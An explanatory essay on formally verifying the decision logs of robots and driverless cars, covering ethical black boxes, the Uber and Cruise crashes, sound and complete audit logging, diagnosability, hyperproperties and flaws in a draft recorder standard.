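# Formal Verification of Decision Logs in Robots and Other Autonomous Systems

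## What a robot's log is for and how it can be wrong

A decision log is the time-stamped record that a robot, driverless car or other autonomous system keeps of its inputs, its decisions, the stated reasons for them and its actions. The recorder is the device or software module that writes and keeps the log. Users may consult the log to learn why a machine did something odd, and accident investigators use it to learn why someone was hurt. The log helps them only if it is accurate. Formal verification is one way to gain assurance that it is. It uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precisely stated requirement.

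If a vehicle hits a woman and its log contains no entry for a person, an investigator might ask whether the vehicle failed to detect her.

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In that timeline, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Using radar, it first classified her as "vehicle". Using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it then classified her as "other", switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times, and then changed to "bicycle", "other"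 and "bicycle" again. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so for most of that time it predicted that she would stay put or travel along the neighbouring lane, clear of the car. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

An investigator would find no pedestrians in this log but would quickly find her by looking at every tracked object. The log seems to have recorded the software's computations well, but those computations were wrong. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds later. Because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell from the log whether the slowdown had begun by then.

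### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that all robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status. They called it an ethical black box (EBB) because it would be unethical not to have one, as Winfield, Winkle and colleagues later explained in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

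In a blog post about the proposal, Winfield (2017) argued that without such a device nobody could properly investigate a robot accident. This is a little overstated, since the NTSB was able to investigate the Tempe crash using Uber's proprietary data. But the agency needed Uber to hand over the data and play it back. If the manufacturer had been less cooperative or had recorded less, the investigators would have had much less evidence.

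Much of the EBB's design comes from aircraft recorders and the event data recorders in cars. It is a rugged unit that stamps records with the time and date, and new records replace old ones in its limited memory. For Pepper, a social robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, Winfield and colleagues propose recording camera images, sound, joint positions, speech output, battery level, network status, location and the control software's high-level decisions. A later paper, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), offers a draft open standard for the device. Data should flow only from the robot to the recorder, a property called passivity, so that the recorder never affects the robot's behaviour.

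Different readers need different things from a robot's log. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) distinguish users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A user may need one plain sentence about why the robot stopped. A certifier needs evidence about the decision process before anything has gone wrong. Investigators ask what happened, why it happened and what to change, and they traditionally keep that work separate from assigning blame. Courts do assign liability, but US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in civil suits for damages, so a court would have to rely on the underlying evidence, including logs.

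A robot's log records only part of what happened. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident with role-playing volunteers. The investigators interviewed the victim and the witnesses and weighed their testimony alongside the EBB data.

### One decision, five links

A log entry is the result of a chain of events, and an error at any point in the chain can make the entry wrong. For example, Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes Winfield's early EBB code for the ePuck, a research robot with two motors and eight infrared sensors. One possible entry contains a code for "turn left", an angle of 40 degrees, and the reason "avoid obstacle right". The table follows that decision from the sensors to the person who hears about it.

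| Link | What should happen | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The infrared sensors register an object on the right | A dirty sensor registers an object that is not there |
| Deciding | The control program selects a left turn because of that object | The program turns for some other cause, and attaches the obstacle reason anyway |
| Writing | The recorder writes an entry with the time, the turn and the reason | The recorder writes nothing |
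| Storing | The entry stays in memory as written | Newer data overwrite the entry, or somebody edits it |
| Reporting | An engineer tells the investigator about the turn and the reason for it | The engineer's summary omits that the turn led into a person's path |

Perhaps the most familiar problem is a false sensor reading, which a log may record faithfully. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless vehicle operated by Cruise, which struck her. According to the outside engineering analysis that Cruise released in January 2024, the vehicle's software classified this frontal collision as a side impact. It therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. The sensors may have worked and the software misinterpreted their data, but the effect on a log is much the same. An entry reading "side impact,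 pull over" would match the decision exactly but misdescribe the collision. A partial remedy is to record the raw signal alongside the software's interpretation. For Pepper's speech commands, Winfield and colleagues want the log to include both the microphone audio and the speech recogniser's text, so that an investigator can compare them.

A wrong reason is harder to spot because it usually looks sensible. In Winfield's format, the reason is a short piece of text or a numeric code, and nothing in the format ties it to the condition that triggered the turn. If a programmer changed the condition but forgot to update the text, the log would fill with plausible but false reasons. A faithful reason, one that reflects what actually produced the decision, is even harder to get from a machine learning system, which may weigh a million numerical features in a single decision. In *Towards Moral Autonomous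 Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out that any explanation short enough for a person to read will list a few of these features and ignore the rest, so it has to be "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie".

Missing entries are also hard to interpret because they can have more than one explanation. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to call for help. The EBB data hold no record of the fall, which could mean either that the robot never detected it or that the recorder dropped the entry. Other entries show that the robot never detected it. The robot had repeatedly lost its connection to the home's central hub, which carried data from the fall sensors around the flat, and had asked aloud for help with the connection. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant had almost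 certainly damaged the robot's own sensors too. If the recorder had kept only "important" events, the investigators might not have been able to tell which explanation was right.

A recorder can also leave out an event while working as its designers intended. Under US rules, an event data recorder in a car must preserve its data when the car's velocity changes by 8 km/h or more. *Event Data Recorder Trigger Probability in the Crash Investigation Sampling System Database* (2024) notes that this threshold is separate from the one for the airbags, so a crash can leave a record even if the airbags don't deploy. But hitting a pedestrian or cyclist often does not slow a car by that much. Streetsblog (2012) reported that these collisions often fail to trigger a recording, and that the heavier the car, the less likely a recording becomes.

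A log entry can be overwritten or deliberately altered after it is recorded. A flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, so a robot that keeps running after an accident may overwrite the evidence. Rose's investigators extract their data as a plain text table, and anyone with write access to such a file could change a row without leaving a trace. Engineers can make storage tamper-evident, which means that changes can be detected even if they aren't prevented.

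The last step, reporting what was recorded, often depends on people, who can leave out an event even if the robot sensed, wrote and stored it perfectly. Cruise had video of the dragging, and by the morning after the crash more than 100 of its employees knew what had happened. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2024) describes what Cruise told the federal road safety regulator. In a video call, Cruise staff did not mention the dragging, and technical problems kept that part of the video from playing. A written report that afternoon also omitted it, as did another ten days after the crash, although Cruise had by then supplied the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with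 intent to influence the investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

### What it means to prove something about a log

Engineers mostly look for faults by testing, which means running a system on chosen inputs and seeing whether it misbehaves. But there are usually too many possible inputs to try them all. If each of the ePuck's eight infrared sensors could return only ten values, there would be 10⁸ combinations at a single instant and 10¹⁶ over two instants. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge testing and simulation alone insufficient for autonomous robots. They turn to formal methods, which they define as mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying software.

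Four families of formal methods matter for logs, and one simple requirement can illustrate them. At the end of every control cycle, the list of commands in the log must be identical to the list sent to the motors.

In a deductive proof, a person derives the requirement from the program by logical rules, usually with software that checks each step. Both lists start empty. Suppose the program adds the same command to both in each cycle. If the lists match before a cycle, they match after it, so they match after any number of cycles, whatever the sensors return. Nobody has to try the hundred million combinations. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes a proof of this general kind, made with the prover KeYmaera, about a model of a robotic ground vehicle. The model includes the expected environment and starting conditions alongside the safety condition,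 so a reader can see what the guarantee depends on. Deductive proofs take a lot of skilled labour.

Model checking automates more of the work. A program explores every reachable state of a model of the system and, if the requirement fails, typically prints a trace, the sequence of states that led to the failure. Suppose the recorder holds new entries in a queue with room for four while slow storage catches up. The model checker would find the case where a fifth command arrives while the queue is full and its entry is lost, which a tester might never try. It would miss this failure if the engineer had left the queue out of the model. The number of states also grows very quickly with the size of the system, so engineers have to simplify the model.

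Programmers routinely use type checking to catch mistakes, such as adding a number to a name, before a program runs. The checker reads the program's text and rejects the program if its parts do not fit together. A designer could make the motors accept only values of a type called "logged command", and allow only one function to create such values, a function that also writes the log entry. The checker would then reject any program that tried to turn the robot without logging the turn. This rules out the fault in every run, whereas a test examines only one. Type checking suits fairly simple requirements, and it rejects some programs that would have behaved correctly.

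Runtime verification takes place while the robot works. A runtime monitor compares the events of the running system with a formal property and raises an alarm if, for example, the motors receive a command and no matching log entry appears. Like a test, it checks only the runs that occur, so it cannot guarantee that future runs will satisfy the property. But it checks the situations the robot meets in use, such as in someone's kitchen, rather than cases that testers chose in advance, and it can keep doing so for as long as the robot is in service.

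All four methods compare a system with a specification, a precise statement of what the system should do, but none can be used to check whether the specification itself is right. An engineer could correctly prove that a car's recorder preserves every event above the 8 km/h threshold, and the record would still omit a collision in which the car struck a cyclist and its speed changed by less than that.

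Every proof also depends on a trusted base, which is the hardware, software and assumptions that the proof doesn't cover. The argument about the two lists assumes that adding an entry always succeeds, that the compiler translated the program correctly and that nobody has replaced the software since. If the memory fills up, the first assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. The size of real systems also limits what engineers can prove. Charisi and colleagues expected fully formal verification to be unrealistic for complete, complex systems, partly because some of their components learn, but thought that engineers could still prove properties of core parts and of outputs.

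In computer security, a "transparency log" is a public ledger that lets anyone see additions and should let nobody remove anything. Its best-known use is certificate transparency, in which a browser accepts a website's identity certificate only with proof that the certificate appears in such a ledger. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) explains that the design does not require anyone to trust the ledger, because anyone can verify the data it returns. However, an earlier formal proof about certificate transparency modelled the ledger as a trusted database that all parties shared, so the proof's trusted base included a ledger that the design does not require anyone to trust. When applied to a robot, "transparency log" means the machine's own decision log, which need not be public.

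## What it means for a log to be accurate

Engineers cannot prove that a log is accurate until somebody has stated exactly what it should contain. The most useful definitions come from computer security. Some hospitals, for example, let doctors override access controls in an emergency (called "breaking the glass") and rely on the software to log every patient file they then open. Programmers usually write such logging code by hand and sometimes miss events. *Correct Audit Logging* (Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka, 2016) defines a correct log for any program, so its definitions also apply to a robot's control software.

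A trace is the sequence of states that a program passes through in one run. A logging specification is a function that takes any trace and returns exactly the information that the log of that run should hold, whatever the recorder actually wrote. In the hospital, that information is every reading of a patient file after someone "breaks the glass" (overrides the access controls in an emergency), along with that person's identity. The specification is separate from any question that people later use the log to answer. If one patient's details leak, the hospital will want to know who read that patient's files. Nobody can know in advance which patient that will be, so the software has to log readings of every patient's files.

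Comparing a log with a specification requires a way to say that one body of information contains another. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues use information algebra for this, a mathematical theory in which an operation, ⊗, combines two pieces of information. They write X ≤ Y when X ⊗ Y = Y, which means that X adds nothing to Y. If the information is a set of separate facts, ⊗ pools them, and X ≤ Y means that every fact in X is also in Y. If the information is a set of logical statements, it also includes everything that follows from them.

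Let LS(τ) be the information that the specification requires for the trace τ, and let info(L) be the information in the log L. Then:

- L is sound if info(L) ≤ LS(τ).
- L is complete if LS(τ) ≤ info(L).

A log that is both sound and complete holds exactly the required information.

### Five decisions

Suppose a delivery robot makes five decisions in a corridor. For each decision, its logging specification requires a record of the time, the action, and the condition in the program that triggered it.

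| Decision | Time | Action | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:01 | Drive forward | Path clear |
| 2 | 10:00:04 | Turn left | Obstacle on the right |
| 3 | 10:00:06 | Drive forward | Path clear |
| 4 | 10:00:09 | Stop | Obstacle ahead |
| 5 | 10:00:15 | Reverse | Obstacle ahead |

Here is how the definitions classify some of the logs that a recorder might produce for this run.

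| Contents of the log | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| All five decisions, as above | Yes | Yes |
| Decisions 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Yes | No |
| All five, plus a horn signal at 10:00:08 that never happened | No | Yes |
| All five, but with "battery low" as the reason for decision 4 | No | No |
| Nothing | Yes | No |

The log with the replaced reason is neither sound nor complete, because it contains a reason that the specification does not allow and lacks the one it requires. The empty log is sound in every run, so a recorder that never worked would pass any test of soundness. Completeness alone is just as easy to achieve. In the version with logical statements, a log that contradicts itself implies every statement, so it is complete for any specification.

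Soundness is stricter than truthfulness. If the recorder also kept a genuine photograph of a passer-by, the log would be unsound, because the specification doesn't require photographs. This strictness is useful because, as Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues point out, recording everything slows a system down and produces logs so large that people stop reading them. In somebody's home, extra entries also intrude on privacy.

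Soundness can also be too lenient, because a specification may add information that the trace doesn't contain. OpenMRS, the open-source medical records system on which Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues tried their method, attaches a readable label to each sensitive operation that no other part of the program uses. A robot's specification could similarly attach the text "avoid obstacle right" to one branch of the control program. If that text misdescribed the branch, a log containing it would still be sound and complete. The corridor robot's specification avoids this problem by requiring the log to contain the triggering condition itself.

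Investigators can rely on the entries in a sound log, and if the log is also complete, they can draw conclusions from missing entries. A proof that the log held every detected fall would have let Rose's investigators conclude from the missing entry alone that her robot never detected hers. Without such a proof, the cautious approach is to treat a missing fact as unknown. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents an algorithm that takes this approach, checking policies against logs in which a fact can be true, false or unknown. The gaps it allows for include facts that the log doesn't cover, moments that left no record, and events that haven't happened yet.

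Logs also change format, for example when investigators export them to a table. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues require such a conversion to be monotone, meaning that if X ≤ Y before the conversion, the same holds afterwards. A sound log then stays sound when compared with the converted specification. But a conversion that deletes every reason is also monotone, and after it the log that listed a low battery as the reason for decision 4 would match the converted specification. Investigators would therefore want to know what a conversion discards as well as whether it is monotone.

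### A true record of a false reading

A logging specification is a function of the program's trace, and the outside world affects that trace only through the robot's sensors. Suppose the corridor was empty at 10:00:09 and dirt on the sensor produced the obstacle reading. The entry "stop, obstacle ahead" is still sound, because the program did stop in response to that reading.

Under these definitions, an entry that describes the world correctly can still be unsound. If a specification had required the Cruise software's own classification of the collision, which was "side impact", a log that correctly read "frontal collision" would have been unsound. Investigators need the software's classification to find its mistake, but anyone who took "sound" to mean "true" would wrongly conclude that the collision was a side impact. A proof that the recorder is sound therefore doesn't replace sensor tests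 or witnesses.

The same goes for the time stamps. If the robot's clock runs three minutes slow, a sound log will be three minutes wrong throughout.

### Accuracy at every moment

An accident can end a run at any point, so a log must be accurate throughout the run. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues call a trace ideally instrumented if the log is sound and complete after each step of the run. The corridor robot's log must hold exactly three entries after decision 3 and exactly four after decision 4.

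The specification must make each piece of required information due after a finite number of steps. "Record that the robot never reached its charging dock" breaks this condition because a recorder could not confirm it at any point in an endless run. "Record that the robot did not reach its dock within ten minutes" is acceptable.

Under this condition, they prove that the set of ideally instrumented traces is a safety property in the technical sense. A run violates a safety property only if some "bad thing" happens, and Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain that the bad thing must be detectable in finite time and impossible to put right later. The proof is only a few lines long in a fuller account by Amir-Mohammadian, Chong and Skalka (2015), *The Theory and Practice of Correct Audit Logging*. If a trace is not ideally instrumented, the log first becomes wrong after finitely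 many steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can change that.

The theorem matters because a monitor can catch the violation of a safety property as soon as it occurs. A monitor can never detect the violation of a liveness property, such as the requirement that every decision eventually appear in the log. If decision 4 is still missing after an hour, it might yet appear in the next minute, so the monitor never has grounds to raise an alarm.

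For safety properties, a monitor can also repair the log. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues describe an edit automaton, a monitor that can add to a run as well as observe it. In the hospital case, it keeps track of who has broken the glass. When one of those people opens a patient's file and the log has no matching entry, the automaton adds one. For their own software, the researchers preferred to build the logging into the program.

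Few recorders achieve the ideal, because writing to storage is slow. Software commonly holds new entries in memory and writes them to storage in batches, so the stored log is incomplete until the next batch. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and writes every two seconds could lose its record of the last twenty if a collision cuts its power. Those are probably the decisions investigators most want to see.

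Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues face the same difficulty in OpenMRS. Their tool uses a separate thread to work out what to log, so the medical software doesn't have to wait. But their proof is about a small model language in which the log is part of the program's state and logging takes no time on the program's clock. They note that a designer could make the program pause until each write finishes. In a robot, though, a slow disk could then delay a braking command, which would violate passivity.

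One compromise is to set a deadline, such as requiring every decision to reach storage within 200 milliseconds. This is again a safety property, because a monitor can detect a missed deadline. An investigator with proof that the system meets this requirement would know that only decisions from the last 200 milliseconds before a power failure could be missing from the log.

Any such proof has a trusted base, the components it assumes work correctly. Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues trust the tool that inserts the logging code, the compiler, and the environment in which the program runs, but not the program itself, whose author may have tried to evade the logging. Their guarantee does not cover tampering with the log after the program has written it.

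### When an accurate log leaves the question open

Amir-Mohammadian and colleagues observe that any query to a sound and complete log returns the same answer as it would from an ideal log. But an ideal log contains only what the specification requires. If the corridor robot's specification had left out the triggering conditions, a sound and complete log would show that the robot stopped at 10:00:09 but not why. An investigator needs a sufficient log, one with enough information to answer the question at hand.

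Control engineers have long studied a version of this problem, because the operator of a factory or power plant sees only some of what happens inside it. Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995. A system is diagnosable if, within a bounded number of steps after a fault of any given type, the observations are enough to establish that a fault of that type has occurred. This means that every possible run with the same observations contains a fault of that type. For a robot's recorder, the observations are the log entries.

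A small automaton (a list of states and the events that lead from one to another) illustrates the definition. A robot drives along an empty test corridor, so any obstacle it detects is a false detection. Either of two faults can cause one.

| State | Event | Log entry | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The sensor reads "clear" and the robot drives on | "clear, go" | Working |
| Working | The sensor's lens gets dirty | None | Dirty lens |
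| Working | The sensor's cable comes loose | None | Loose cable |
| Dirty lens | The sensor reads "obstacle" and the robot stays still | "obstacle, stop" | Dirty lens |
| Loose cable | The sensor reads "obstacle" and the robot stays still | "obstacle, stop" | Loose cable |

Suppose the log reads "clear, go", "clear, go", "obstacle, stop", and then repeats "obstacle, stop" forever. The first "obstacle, stop" proves that something is wrong with the robot. The system is diagnosable with a delay of one entry if we only need to detect that a fault has occurred, but it isn't diagnosable if we need to identify the fault, because a dirty lens and a loose cable produce the same entries forever.

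The recorder in this example works correctly, because its log is sound and complete for a specification that requires each reading and each action. The remedy is to change the specification. If a loose cable gives zero volts and a dirty lens gives a weak signal, recording the voltage would distinguish the two faults.

The result depends on the model, which is part of the trusted base. If a software bug could also cause false obstacle readings and the engineer had left it out of the model, the analysis would overstate what the improved log can prove. The standard theory also assumes that the system never halts and that it cannot run forever without producing an observation (Zhao, Yin and Li, 2022, *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*). A robot that loses power immediately after a fault violates the first assumption.

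### Comparing pairs of runs

"Obstacle, stop" is ambiguous only because two different runs can produce it, so nobody could discover the ambiguity by studying either run alone. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty for requirements that depend on a system's whole set of possible runs, or traces. An ordinary trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system represented by the set of all its traces. Finkbeiner's (2025) survey, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, includes requirements about knowledge and information flow among hyperproperties.

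For a decision log, a natural requirement is that equal logs imply equal decisions. Write log(t, n) for the log of run t after n steps, and dec(t, n) for the decisions made by then, including their triggering conditions. For every two runs t and t′ and every n:

log(t, n) = log(t′, n) implies dec(t, n) = dec(t′, n)

Security researchers use requirements of almost the same form to keep secrets, although a log is meant to reveal information. Observational determinism, one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, requires that if two runs look the same at the start to a user without clearance, they continue to look the same to that user, whatever secret data the system is handling. Diagnosability also fits this form. Zhao and colleagues express it by requiring that if two runs give the same observations and one contains a fault, the other does too. They write this in HyperLTL, a logic whose formulas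 can refer to several traces at once, so engineers can check it with existing model checkers.

Engineers can check a requirement about pairs of runs by combining the control program with a copy of itself in which every variable is renamed. The requirement then becomes an ordinary one about the combined program, that whenever the two logs are equal, the two lists of decisions are equal.

Suppose a robot stops if an obstacle is closer than 20 centimetres or if its battery falls below 10 per cent, and its log records only the action. A model checker would look for inputs that make two copies of the robot produce the same log under different triggering conditions. It might give the first copy an obstacle at 15 centimetres and a battery at 80 per cent, and the second an obstacle at 90 centimetres and a battery at 5 per cent. Both copies log "stop", the first because of the obstacle and the second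 because of the battery. This example shows the engineer two situations that an investigator could not tell apart from the log, and the engineer can then add the triggering condition to the specification.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that this technique works for a whole class of requirements. They call a hyperproperty k-safety if at most k finite traces are enough to show any violation. A system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of it, running in parallel, satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property. "Equal logs imply equal decisions" needs two copies and a comparison after every step. If engineers compared only the full logs of endless runs, two logs that had matched so far might still differ later, so no finite pair of traces could establish a violation. Because of buffering, two copies may also decide differently before either has written anything, so the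 requirement has to allow for the delay.

This test checks whether the log distinguishes between runs, so it cannot replace soundness and completeness. A recorder that swapped "left" and "right" in every entry would pass, since different decisions would still produce different logs. If engineers have already proved that the recorder's logs will be sound and complete, they can apply the test to the logging specification alone, before anyone builds the recorder.

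An investigator may also want to know what would have changed the outcome. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, formalise this, also by comparing runs: an observer knows something only if it is true in every run that looks the same to that observer. Their example is a simplified hiring system. In each round, a recruiter chooses a preferred job field and gender, and an applicant who matches both gets an offer. The applicant can see these preferences afterwards in one version of the system but not in the other. A woman who applied for an IT job when the recruiter wanted a woman for sales gets no offer in either version, but only the first version lets her know that applying for sales would have changed the result. Both versions can produce the same sequences of applications and offers, so testing those outcomes could not distinguish them. Similarly,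 two robots could drive identically while only one kept a log that explained its driving.

Recording more makes it possible to identify more causes, but it can expose private information. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025), Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber model an auction in which the price falls until somebody bids. A bidder who can see only their own bids may lose without knowing how much earlier they should have bid. Revealing everyone's bids would tell them, but it would violate the other bidders' privacy. In another version, the bids stay hidden but everyone receives a signal when the first one arrives, which is enough for a loser to work out when they should have bid. A care robot's designer could similarly look for log entries that let an investigator answer likely questions without recording everything that happens in the home.

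Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can always decide whether a finite-state system meets such a requirement, but the computation may be large. Even for the simpler two-copy check, a model with 1,000 states can have a million pairs of states. The prototype by Finkbeiner and colleagues handles systems with up to several thousand states, far fewer than the hundred million sensor combinations in the ePuck example, so engineers would have to check a much smaller model of the robot's decision logic.

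## A draft standard for robot recorders, checked as a specification

Proving something about an EBB requires a specification of what it should record. The closest to one is draft 0.1 of an open standard, which Winfield and colleagues offered for comment in 2022. It describes a software module that runs inside the robot's controller or connects to it over a network. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

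The recorder keeps three types of record.

| Record | How many | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Names of the robot, its manufacturer and the recorder; contact details of a responsible person | Robot's version and serial number, operator |
| Data data (a summary of the store) | One | Number of robot data records, position of the next one to write, dates and times of the oldest and newest | Manufacturer's own fields |
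| Robot data | Up to a fixed maximum | Time on the robot's clock | Motor commands and positions, sensor readings, sound, camera images, user commands, spoken or written replies, decisions, battery and WiFi status |

Each record also contains its length, the date and time on the recorder's clock, and a checksum, which is a short number computed from the record's contents. If a few characters change by accident, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match the contents.

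The decision field holds a four-digit code and, optionally, a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot records code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". According to a comment beside the example, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right, but the comment isn't part of the record. An investigator would need the manufacturer's list of codes to learn that 0020 means a left turn, and the draft has no field for that list.

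A bigger weakness is that the whole decision field is optional. A recorder that wrote only time stamps, lengths and checksums into its robot data records would conform to the draft. The draft also doesn't fix when a record is due. It suggests recording motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and user commands as they occur, but it suggests no rate for decisions. The draft therefore defines a record format, and a manufacturer would have to add the logging specification. For decisions, it might be enough to use the corridor robot's rule, which is to record each action and the condition that triggered it.

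Winfield promised further versions, but none seems to have followed. The draft came out of a research project called RoboTIPS. The project's list of papers, *publications and useful links*, runs to 2025 and includes only the 2022 version. The team also planned an open-source library of recorders, which does not appear to be public, although Winfield's blog posts include parts of the code. The known uses are research trials. RoboTIPS staged mock investigations with a Pepper care robot in 2022 and a toy robot dog in 2023. In both, EBB data helped the investigators work out the robot's part in events.

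### The store as a state machine

The draft describes its store in prose. The state machine below is a reconstruction from that prose and is not part of the standard. It has four variables:

- n, the maximum number of robot data records
- S, a row of n slots, all empty at first
- c, the number of robot data records written so far, which starts at 0
- D, the summary record

The machine's only action is writing a record. It puts the record in slot (c mod n) + 1, adds one to c and updates D. If n is 3, the first three records fill slots 1 to 3, and the fourth replaces the first.

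An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the machine can reach. An engineer proves one by showing that it is true at the start and that no action can make it false. A correct store should satisfy at least these five:

1. S holds the most recent n records, or all of them if there are fewer than n.
2. The count and the oldest and newest dates in D match S.
3. No record in S is later than the date and time of D itself.
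4. In the order of writing, the recorder's time stamps never go backwards.
5. Every record has its required fields in the right format, and its stated length and checksum match its contents.

The first is easy to prove because each write to a full store replaces exactly the oldest record. The fourth holds only if nobody sets the recorder's clock back, so the clock belongs to the trusted base.

The draft's own text and examples break several of these invariants or make them impossible to check.

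| Item | In one place | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 64 bits | 8 hexadecimal characters (32 bits), or 4 characters |
| Date | 12 characters in the notes | 10 characters in the tables |
| Recorder's time | 10 characters in the notes | 12 characters in the tables |
| Length of the sample summary | 130 characters, as stated in the record | 112 for the data alone, 152 with the field labels |
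| Sample summary | Written on 20 April 2022 | Newest entry dated 1 May 2022 |
| Robot's clock time | Required in every robot data record | Missing from the sample record |
| "Run" command in a sample sequence | Follows a record stamped 08:40:38 | Stamped 08:40:27.1 |

Most of these look like slips in a first draft, and a person can easily resolve some of them. For example, the date "2022:04:20" has ten characters, so the tables are right and the notes have swapped the two lengths. But if one programmer implemented a 64-bit checksum and another a 32-bit one, the second programmer's reader would reject every record from the first programmer's recorder as corrupt. The misdated "Run" command could also mislead an investigator. It has the same time stamp as an earlier "Halt" command, which makes it look as if the user cancelled the halt immediately, but its position in the sequence suggests a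 delay of 11 to 13 seconds.

The model also exposes two problems with the design. It assumes that every record fits its slot, but a record with only the required fields takes fewer than 100 characters, and one with a camera image takes hundreds of thousands. A camera record that replaced a short one in place would overwrite the records after it. Equal slots would prevent this, but each would have to hold the longest record the draft allows, 99,999,999 characters, so 400 slots would take 40 gigabytes. A recorder could use less storage by deleting as many of the oldest records as the new one needs. The number of records would then vary, so the first invariant would have to change.

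The second problem arises if the power fails after the recorder has written a record but before it has updated the summary. The summary still gives that record's position as the next one to write. If the recorder used the summary when it restarted, it would overwrite the last record before the failure, which may be the one investigators most need. A serial number in every record would prevent this, because the recorder could find the last record by looking for the highest number. Gaps in the numbering would also reveal lost records.

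The checksum would detect a record that the power failure left half written. It does not protect against deliberate changes, because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic function and anyone who edits a record can compute a matching checksum.

### How far back the log reaches

At a steady w records per second, a store of n records fills in n/w seconds. The draft's sample summary lists 400 records, which would fill in under seven minutes at one record per second. With motor and sensor records every two seconds and a camera record every ten, the recorder writes 0.6 records per second and the store fills in about eleven minutes. In Winfield's mock accident, the paramedic found the Pepper robot still wandering around, so with a store this small, the robot could have overwritten its record of the fall before help arrived.

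A larger store need not be expensive. Keeping 24 hours at one record per second takes 86,400 records. Camera images take up most of the space. At the draft's sample size of 307,200 bytes, with each byte stored as two hexadecimal characters, one image every ten seconds comes to about 5.3 gigabytes a day. A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold about six days. Recording everything takes far more space. *Boxi* (2025) describes a research rig with several cameras and laser scanners that records about 25 gigabytes in ten minutes, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in under seven hours.

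The write rate also varies, because user commands create extra records. Giving the 400-record robot 400 commands would erase all its earlier records. A guarantee must therefore use the highest possible rate, w_max, and cover a window of W = n/w_max seconds. Completeness then means that, at every moment, the log holds everything the logging specification requires for the last W seconds. Soundness still applies to the whole run, because at quieter times the store also holds records more than W seconds old, which are still accurate.

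An investigator can draw conclusions from a missing entry only within the window, because outside it the recorder may have reused the space. Winfield and colleagues found a related ambiguity in the exoskeleton trial, where records containing only zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. They recommended adding a regular "heartbeat" record to show that the robot was powered up and working.

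Recording at fixed intervals leaves gaps even inside the window. If a robot makes ten decisions a second and the recorder saves only the current one every two seconds, 19 out of 20 decisions are not logged. Recording every decision would close the gaps, but a store of 400 records would then cover only 40 seconds.

Privacy rules may also set a maximum time for keeping records. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that would require data to be deleted within set time limits, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The draft EBB deletes records only when it needs the space, so a robot left unused for a year keeps its old records all year. To comply with an age limit, the state machine would need a second action that deletes expired records.

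### Passivity as noninterference

A formal version of passivity compares pairs of runs. Write B(i, R) for the robot's behaviour when it receives the inputs i and its recorder behaves in the way R. Then for all inputs i and all recorder behaviours R and R′:

B(i, R) = B(i, R′)

The robot must behave the same way whether the recorder works normally, fills up, crashes or sends nonsense. Security researchers call this kind of requirement noninterference, and typically use it to ensure that secret data do not affect what the public can see. Here, the recorder takes the place of the secret data. An engineer can apply the two-copy check by giving both copies the same inputs but different recorder behaviour.

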